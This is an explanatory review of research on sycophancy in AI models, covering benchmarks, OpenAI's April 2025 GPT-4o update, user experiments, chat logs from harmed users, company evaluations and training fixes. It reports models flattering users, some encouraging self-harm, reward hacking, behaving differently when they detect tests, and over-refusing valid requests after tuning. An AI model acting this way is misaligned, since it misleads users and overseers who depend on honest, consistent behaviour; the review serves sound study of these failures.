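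For the paracetamol message, the rewritten question would be "Is the limit 8 grams a day?", which makes a correction easier. But it leaves out that the user believes the wrong number and may already be taking that dose. An assistant that receives only the question could give the right limit without asking how much the user has taken today. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting could change what the user meant, especially on medical subjects.

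Replacing "I" with "the user" cut the odds by only about 21% in their experiment. Cheng and colleagues rewrote whole posts in the third person and got a larger but mixed result. The rate at which GPT-4o validated writers who were at fault fell from 76 to 32 percentage points above the human rate, but the rate at which it accepted the writers' framing rose slightly, from 34 to 41 points above the human rate.

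The wording of a test prompt can produce most of the behaviour the test measures. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user on 93% of selected topics when the prompt was framed as a casual chat with a friend, but on only 5% with neutral framing and 2% with expert framing. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies vary only a few features of the prompt and report a single flip rate.

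### Requests that rest on a mistake

Users can also make a mistake in the request itself. Tylenol is a US brand of acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol. A user who doesn't know this might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, and any answer that accepts the premise will be false.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this kind of over-compliance with 50 drugs. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter warning people about new side effects of a drug and telling them to take the same drug under its other name instead. In earlier work, these models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they probably did not comply out of ignorance. The researchers then added two hints to the prompt, telling the model that it could refuse and asking it to recall how the two names were related.

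| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | At least 66% |

A hint that they could refuse was enough to raise the refusal rates of GPT-4 and GPT-4o above 60%. With both hints, these two models also explained the error whenever they refused. Llama 3 8B mostly refused without explaining why, which would leave a confused patient no better informed.

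The hints show that the models could use the relevant knowledge but did not use it by default. Chen and colleagues attribute this default to training that emphasizes helpfulness, including RLHF. This is plausible, but SFT alone could produce the same result if nearly every example shows an assistant carrying out the instruction. The hints can't distinguish these explanations because they change only the prompt. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and none reasons at length before replying, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about assistants in late 2026.

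The researchers also fine-tuned the two smaller models on 300 illogical requests paired with good refusals. On requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 30% to 99%. The models also improved on requests about singers, writers and places with two names. Scores on general tests of knowledge barely changed.

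Chen and colleagues' own check gives reason to doubt their conclusion that the models did not become too ready to refuse. Of 20 legitimate requests, such as announcing a real drug recall, the tuned GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 and the tuned Llama model 12. Refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious problem in a medical assistant, although 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

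### Answer quality and the user's background

Users reveal their background through what they say about themselves and how they write. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions.

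On the misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English than without a biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were small and not significant. The largest drop overall was for less educated non-native speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In some refusals, Claude wrote that the subject was outside the user's life experience, though it answered the same question for others.

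Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies exaggerate their subjects, and the models may have responded to the exaggeration. In De Marez and colleagues' tests, simply stating who the user was had almost no effect on factual answers.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that RLHF contributes to the gap because raters with less expertise may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. For this to harm only less educated users, the reward model would need some sign of the rater's education, which the raters' messages in HH-RLHF might have given. The researchers also suggest bias in the training text as a cause. They tested only finished models, so they could not tell whether preference training had widened or narrowed the gap.

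In a more recent audit, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model answered every request for career advice from eight identity groups, though the tone of the replies varied. Career advice is a much easier test than questions about misconceptions, so these results don't show that the earlier pattern of refusals has disappeared.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, examined the effect of writing style in prompts that stated nothing about the user. They took real requests for help with writing, translated the Chinese ones into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open-weight models. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but they did reproduce weaker vocabulary, organization and development of ideas, which is a poor outcome for someone who wants help writing better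 English.

Another model rated the overall quality of the replies from one to five. Each one-point improvement in a single aspect of the prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Several aspects usually improve together, so the gap in ratings between the least and most fluent users could be noticeable.

Some of this gap may come from missing information. Zhou and colleagues varied, among other things, how fully the prompt developed its ideas, and a less developed prompt gives the model less information. They tested only the first reply, so a model that asked what the user wanted to say would have received no credit for a better draft it might have written next.

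## Evidence from live use and from studies of users

Most of the tests above used prompts that researchers had written or selected, and nobody acted on the replies. Live use and experiments with people can show how unwarranted agreement affects users, and whether training on users' reactions would reinforce it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

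OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is more detailed, and more cautious about the cause.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many rewards, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval, and their relative weights affect the result. The company believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

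An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction of the 8-gram paracetamol claim 1 point above agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 2 points above the correction. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs reward 0.1, the correction's combined score is 0.7 points higher. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, agreement's is 0.2 points higher. At optimization strength 5, an agreement rate that starts at 30% falls to about 1% with the first weights and rises to 54% with the second.

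OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

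The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and usage. If people tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training on their ratings and in a test based on them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a separate gold score showed when the proxy had stopped being useful, but OpenAI had no equivalent for sycophancy.

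OpenAI established what it changed, what its tests showed and when it acted, but its explanation of the cause is conjecture. The company calls it an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part", and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen cases in which stored information about the user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would isolate that reward's contribution.

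The hidden instructions are another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them from the updated model and compared them with the instructions in use after the rollback, finding changes that might explain the flattery. This comparison can't settle the matter, because OpenAI had rewritten the instructions on Sunday night as a remedy, and a difference between the two versions could come from that rewrite. But OpenAI expected the rewrite to remove much of the harm quickly, so the instructions evidently had some influence on the behaviour.

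The incident is good evidence that a leading company's ordinary post-training can make an assistant much more sycophantic in a single update, without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of human feedback in particular, because the thumbs reward was introduced alongside many other changes. It also provides little evidence about what caused the milder sycophancy of the earlier version.

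OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations before each launch, an early testing phase for volunteers, more weight on expert testers' impressions, and public notes on each update's known limitations. The first account also included a plan to change how OpenAI collects feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

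### How approval affects people who ask for advice

OpenAI's accounts describe what users liked but not how the flattery affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Like the ELEPHANT benchmark, which Cheng also led, the first part of their study compares 11 models with people on 3,027 requests for advice. This time an AI judge decided whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

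The paper's headline result, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. The results chart labels each model's bar with its distance from a human baseline of 39%, and The Decoder reads it the same way. The counts in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper confirm this. Among replies that took a clear position, people approved in 39.1% and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of about 87%. The average gap is 48 points, which is also the figure in the published paper's results section. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did. A rate 49% higher in the usual sense would be only 58%.

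These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which were about 70% of the total for both people and models. When all replies count, the preprint's figures imply that the models explicitly approved in 25% of cases and people in 12%, while the models explicitly disapproved in 3% and people in 19%. The models approved more often, but the bigger difference is that they almost never explicitly disapproved. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from November 2024, so the pattern predates the April update.

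The human baseline may be unusually blunt, as in ELEPHANT, because it comes from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Cheng and colleagues also collected crowdworkers' judgements on a set of posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and report that their conclusions held.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in one of four conflicts whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. One conflict involved a couple who told relatives about a pregnancy shortly after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions either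 to approve or to disapprove.

Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference an approving reply made to these ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
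| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views, but were still substantial for one short conversation. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

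Neither a warmer style nor the label changed these effects significantly. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling replies as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect users. Approval had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective.

One possible reason for the effects is that the approving model rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the disapproving model did so much more often. Both had instructions to be polite and empathic, so they did not differ only in how kind they were.

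Participants preferred the approving replies. In the live chat, they rated these replies 9% higher for quality, reported 8–9% more trust in the model and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. This makes the size of the effects hard to interpret. The disapproving model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user told it. Some of the difference between the conditions may come from criticism lowering people's confidence, and few people would enjoy talking to a model like that. The approving condition was at least realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved at similar rates when they continued the same conversations without the instructions.

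Nobody established who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous ones, such as a partner's annoyance about a visit to an ex's art show. Some participants may have been right, in which case an apology from them would not have been an improvement. The evidence that approval left people worse off is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the person to be wrong. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

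### Why satisfaction ratings can mislead training

If approving replies make people less likely to repair a conflict they caused, and people rate those replies higher, then a reward based on their ratings will favour the worse advice. In the live chats, approval raised the quality rating by 0.46 points. If a developer used that rating directly as the reward, optimization would raise a 30% approval rate to 40% at strength 1 and to 81% at strength 5. The rating gap is probably smaller in real preference data, because raters seldom choose between full approval and outright condemnation. In the audits by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, raters had only a slight preference for inappropriate agreement, or none.

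Collecting feedback over a longer period, as OpenAI proposed, helps only if the feedback measures more than whether users return. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the approving model, so rewarding return visits could have the same flaw as rewarding thumbs-up clicks. A rating some weeks later, when the user knows how the conflict turned out, might be a better signal. Even then, someone who never apologized may not realize that an apology would have helped.

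The researchers suggest that optimizing for immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. Their experiments show that the incentive exists, which makes this plausible. But they trained no models, so the results can't establish how much the incentive contributed to the behaviour of the 11 models they tested. SFT examples full of encouragement could also have produced that behaviour.

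### Chat logs from people who report harm

For ethical reasons, the experiments used short conversations and low-stakes conflicts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined much more serious cases, using the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

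The team wrote descriptions of 28 kinds of message and had Gemini 3 Flash use them to label every message. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, close to the agreement among the raters. Accuracy varied a lot between labels. The team checked every message the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and rejected 12 of the 81 suicide labels and 51 of the 133 violence labels.

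In these logs, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic according to the paper's text, and more than 70% according to a chart that averages across participants. Both figures include messages that merely summarize what the user said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages and can help establish shared understanding. More worryingly, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

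The chatbots also adapted to users' emotional cues in harmful ways. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings. However, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper's chart shows that they encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, though one passage in the text gives 17%.

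These percentages don't apply to ordinary users. The researchers recruited people because they had been harmed, finding them through a survey, a support group and journalists, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study had no comparison group of people who had used chatbots as heavily without harm. Many logs were incomplete, and the researchers had no diagnoses or other clinical records. Public discussion of the subject also includes quite different experiences. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of users' discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT were positive about it, and 1.3% described a loss of trust.

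The order of events in the logs doesn't show what caused what either. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but people already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and keep talking. One user repeatedly pasted in a text designed to preserve the chatbot's personality, so some of the chatbot's behaviour came from the context that users had built up. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and call for research on causes.

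The logs can't isolate the effect of training, but they are a useful source of test cases. Few benchmarks contain conversations this long, or users whose false beliefs develop over weeks with the assistant's help. Researchers could replay the openings of such conversations to successive checkpoints of a model and see when it starts to endorse the delusion.

### The companies' own measurements

Developers can measure sycophancy in live traffic, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI ran both offline and live tests for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before replying. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that, in early live tests of the main model, sycophancy was 69% less common than before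 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live results agree with the offline ones, which means the improvement was not limited to a fixed set of prompts.

Cheng and colleagues tested both models in their preprint, and the improvement appears to have depended on the type of request. GPT-5 explicitly approved of 4% of statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, compared with 15% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But it explicitly approved in 39% of its replies to ordinary requests for advice, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. Approval of ordinary plans is often harmless, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, but an assistant can score lower on sycophancy without becoming less approving in general.

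Anthropic tests for sycophancy with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model plays the user and another grades the conversation. The Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note on announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI. These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies used different prompts, graders and baselines.

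In its more recent system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but reports slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A company that measured only sycophancy would miss this opposite failure.

In its 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from the wider context and the user makes no explicit harmful request. The delusion logs posed a similar problem, since a single message could look harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

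Newer models often recognize such tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit conversations, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model corrects users more readily when it suspects a test, its score will make it seem less sycophantic than it is with real users. Measurements on live traffic, like OpenAI's for GPT-5, are less exposed to this problem, but outsiders can't repeat them without the company's data.

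## Training trials that correct unwarranted agreement

Developers can try to train a model to stop agreeing with users too readily. Ordinary preference data don't record which users are wrong, so they need another source for that information or a method that works without it.

### Early corrections

One approach is to train the model on many examples in which the user's opinion of a claim is unrelated to whether the claim is true. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this with Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models, in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with a claim, and the target reply gave the correct verdict either way.

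The researchers first tested each model on the claims without the professor's opinion and removed those it got wrong. If a model can't classify a claim correctly, the correct verdicts are effectively random labels, and it can't learn that they don't depend on the user's opinion. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training.

With the filter, the models became 4.7–10% less likely to repeat a user's opinion on survey questions. The larger models also stopped endorsing absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user did, but the smallest began to endorse all of them. Training took between 20 minutes on 64 chips and six hours on 512. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) point out in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that the models improved only on survey questions about language research, the subject closest to the training prompts, and not on those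 about philosophy or politics.

Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward instead. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, to tell sycophantic replies from others. They then subtracted its score $S$ from the reward $R$:

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

Shapira and colleagues' minimal penalty has the same form, but Papadatos and Freedman set $\lambda$ by a rule of thumb, so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward. They tested their penalty on requests for feedback on 300 poems, in which the user said they really liked or disliked the poem. For each request, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies. With the original reward, choosing from more replies made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, whereas with the penalty it followed the opinion less closely.

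The experiment did not include training a policy against the new reward, so it can't show whether a model would learn to flatter in ways the probe misses. The method also requires labelled examples and access to the reward model's activations.

### Consistency training

Many models answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. The model's own reply to the question without the suggestion can serve as the training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this idea at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

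Both start from pairs of prompts. A clean prompt might ask for the daily limit of paracetamol, and its wrapped version would add "I think it's 8 grams". In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then makes that answer more probable after the wrapped prompt by minimizing

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

Activation consistency training (ACT) needs only the prompts. It penalizes the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the clean one. The penalty applies at every layer, but only to the text that the two prompts share at the end.

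Before training anything, the researchers tested whether matching activations could work by overwriting a small Gemma model's activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of exam questions, up from 49%. Training the same model with ACT raised the figure from 49% to 64%, about two fifths of the improvement from overwriting.

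Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off. BCT and ACT reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about equally well, and neither clearly reduced accuracy on the plain questions. Fine-tuning on answers that GPT-3.5 had written for an earlier study generally worked less well, which supports using fresh answers from the model itself. DPO, with the clean answer as the preferred response and the wrapped answer as the rejected one, was very effective on the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini.

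The method assumes that the model's clean answer is good. If that answer wrongly gives the limit as 8 grams, consistency training will teach the model to repeat it even to a user who suggests 4. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen problems a model already has. Even when the clean answer is correct, it doesn't address the user's mistake. Rewriting assertions as questions has the same drawback.

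Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to ignore too much of the prompt, and their jailbreak experiments show a related problem. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model then answered only about 76% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After ACT it answered 88%, but it resisted far fewer attacks than after BCT.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

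Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, took a reward from survey research, the Bayesian Truth Serum. It pays respondents for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Here the respondents are 64 replies sampled from one model. Each reply judges a claim true or false and predicts what percentage of people would call it true. A reply that gives answer $k$ earns

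$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{x}\,\|\,y)$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of replies giving that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. The second term penalizes the reply for the error in its own prediction $y$.

Suppose a user insists that the limit is 8 grams. Of the 64 replies, 75% call the claim false, and every reply predicts that 60% will. The first term is $\ln(0.75/0.6)$, or 0.22, for replies that correct the user and −0.47 for those that agree. If every reply had instead predicted 90%, the correcting replies would get −0.18 and the agreeing ones 0.92. The reward depends on the predictions and never uses the correct answer.

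Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest replies receive a higher reward on average in a large group. The proof assumes that replies are produced as if by rational respondents, who each treat their own answer as evidence about what the others will say. It does not show that training reduces sycophancy, and one of the paper's results doesn't fit the theory. Rewarding only accurate predictions, which gives no direct incentive to answer honestly, reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward.

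The researchers trained SmolLM3 on 800 true-or-false questions and tested it on 100 more. A user's statement changed 23% of its answers before training and 4% afterwards. For comparison, they trained the same model with four methods that use the correct answers. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the attention heads linked to sycophancy, and SMART trains on lines of reasoning found by a search.

| Method | Answers changed by the user's statement | Accuracy gain under pressure, in points | Training compute ($10^{17}$ operations) |
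|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 4% | +13 | 9.37 |
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 | At least 1.10 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 | 6.85 |

Wei and colleagues' synthetic-data method did better on both measures with about an eightieth of the compute. The truth serum would therefore be worth the extra compute only where nobody knows the correct answers, and even there it may not work on every model. With the same prompt format, it made no significant difference to Llama 3.2, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. On Phi-3, the share of changed answers fell by 9 percentage points, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of the model to keep.

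### Letting other people veto the advice

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer, so the methods that rely on one don't apply. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead use the interests of the other people involved. In one example, a researcher who is too busy to review conference papers asks whether an AI can write the reviews.

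A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the decision could affect and keeps three, here the papers' authors, the conference's area chair and the user's partner. The model being trained then writes ten replies, some from these people's points of view, so that not every reply sides with the user. The frozen copy labels each reply as endorsing or challenging the user. It then plays each of the three people and the user in turn, and decides whether that person would accept the reply's stance. A reply that all four accept is preferred to one that any of them rejects. The model trains on these pairs of replies with a variant of DPO that also directly raises the probability of the preferred reply. The whole process runs three times.

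The researchers trained four models from different families. On average, the share of explicit verdicts that endorsed a user's plan to do harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. The models cleared 75% of the post writers whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault before training, and 34% after. The share of conflicts in which the models cleared both sides fell from 63% to 27%.

These endorsement rates exclude replies that take no explicit stance, which are the majority for ordinary advice. Counts calculated from the published rates for Qwen3-8B give a fuller picture:

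| Source of 1,000 replies to requests for advice | Explicitly endorse | Explicitly criticize |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 20 |
| Trained model | 137 | 145 |
| People | 190 | 193 |

The trained model endorsed users more often than before, but its criticism increased sevenfold. Both changes brought it closer to the human replies.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adjusted the training settings on separate prompts until the model endorsed users about as often as people did, so the close match between its endorsement rate, 49%, and the human rate, 50%, is less impressive than it looks. With other settings, the rate ranged from 33% to 80%. The rate also fell in every round of training, from 83% after the first to 45% after the third, with no sign of levelling off. The results on harmful plans and Reddit conflicts are stronger evidence, because the researchers kept the same settings for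 them. However, they trained a separate model for each kind of prompt, so they did not show that one model could handle all of them.

The main drawback is that the trained model more often blamed writers whom Reddit users had judged not at fault. It also wrote some replies in the voice of an injured party, and the researchers needed an extra round of training to reduce this. The procedure takes a lot of computation and depends on the model. With the original prompts, the people simulated by Llama 3.1 vetoed every reply, leaving nothing to train on until the researchers had Claude Code adapt the prompts. But the preference data generated with Qwen3-8B also worked on a model four times as large, so a developer may not have to repeat the most computationally intensive step.

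### Writing penalties during training

A penalty chosen before training can't cover tricks that the model has yet to discover. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to like. It can add one penalty at a time, and a penalty lapses when no sampled reply triggers it any more. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list, and each match costs the reply half a point:

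$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

The team, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next message, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They tested it on MindEval, which uses simulated patients and scores responses from 1 to 6. With the reward model alone, the score reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while the reward kept rising. With evolving penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. One model both wrote the penalties and scored the test, but two other judges gave similar results.

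Most of the 20 penalties concern formulaic style. Without them, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. None of the penalties targets agreement with a false belief, so this experiment is better evidence about reward hacking in general than about sycophancy. But several affect how the counsellor responds to the patient. One discourages asking multiple questions at once, another discourages telling patients they have had an insight they never expressed, and a third discourages hedges such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which can be useful grounding acts.

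Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model. They retrained the reward model after adding about 15,000 comparisons, each pairing a good reply with one that triggered a penalty. A policy trained on the new reward model still got worse in the end, mostly by exploiting different habits. Continuing to update the penalties avoids repeated retraining but requires a judge to read every reply.

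### What each method needs

| Method | Known answers | Agreement detector | Paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Yes | No | No |
| Probe penalty | Labelled examples of sycophancy | Yes, the probe | No |
| Consistency training | To write wrong suggestions | No | Yes |
| Truth serum | No | No | Only to choose the final version |
| Pluralistic optimization | Human endorsement rates, for tuning | Yes, the model itself | No |
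| Evolving penalties | No | A judge, mostly of style | No |

Where answers are known, synthetic data is the cheapest option and gave the best results in the one direct comparison. Agreement detectors can extend a correction to advice and opinions. Paired prompts require the developer to decide which cues are irrelevant, and a pair that treated a user's hepatitis as irrelevant would train the model to ignore it.

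### When a corrected model ignores good arguments

The trials on factual questions tested whether models resist wrong suggestions, but not whether they still accept good arguments. Suppose a user has taken five 500-milligram paracetamol tablets today and asks how many more they can take without exceeding 4 grams. The assistant says five. Consider two possible objections:

- "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
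- "Five tablets are 2.5 grams. That leaves 1.5 grams, which is three tablets."

The first gives no reason to prefer another number, though the assistant should check its arithmetic. The second proves the answer wrong, and an assistant that kept its answer would be recommending a total of 5 grams.

Now imagine 100 conversations. In half of them the assistant is right and the user objects without a reason, and in the other half it is wrong and the user supplies a correct proof. Three invented models might respond as follows:

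| Model | Changes after an empty objection | Changes after a proof | Share of answers changed | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 85% | 55 |
| Stubborn | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 50 |
| Discerning | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% | 90 |

A developer who chose the model with the fewest changed answers, or the fewest changes from right to wrong, would pick the stubborn model, which ends with the fewest right answers. Similarly, two training runs in the truth-serum experiments produced models that gave the same answer to nearly every question, so users' statements almost never changed their answers, but one model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

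Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both kinds of change in four open models. They used four datasets covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and algebra. If a model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the next message contained a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. Before any correction, the average rates were:

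| Model | Drops a right answer under pressure | Accepts a reference note | Accepts the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The researchers then used DPO to train each model to keep correct answers under pressure. On the fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1's rate of dropping correct answers fell by 32.9 points, but its acceptance of reference notes fell by 53.7. Across the four models and four datasets, the training reduced capitulation in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, the model also accepted at least one kind of note less often, though some of these drops were small, one only 1.2 points. In the other four cases, all with Qwen3, the training increased capitulation. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced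 similar trade-offs.

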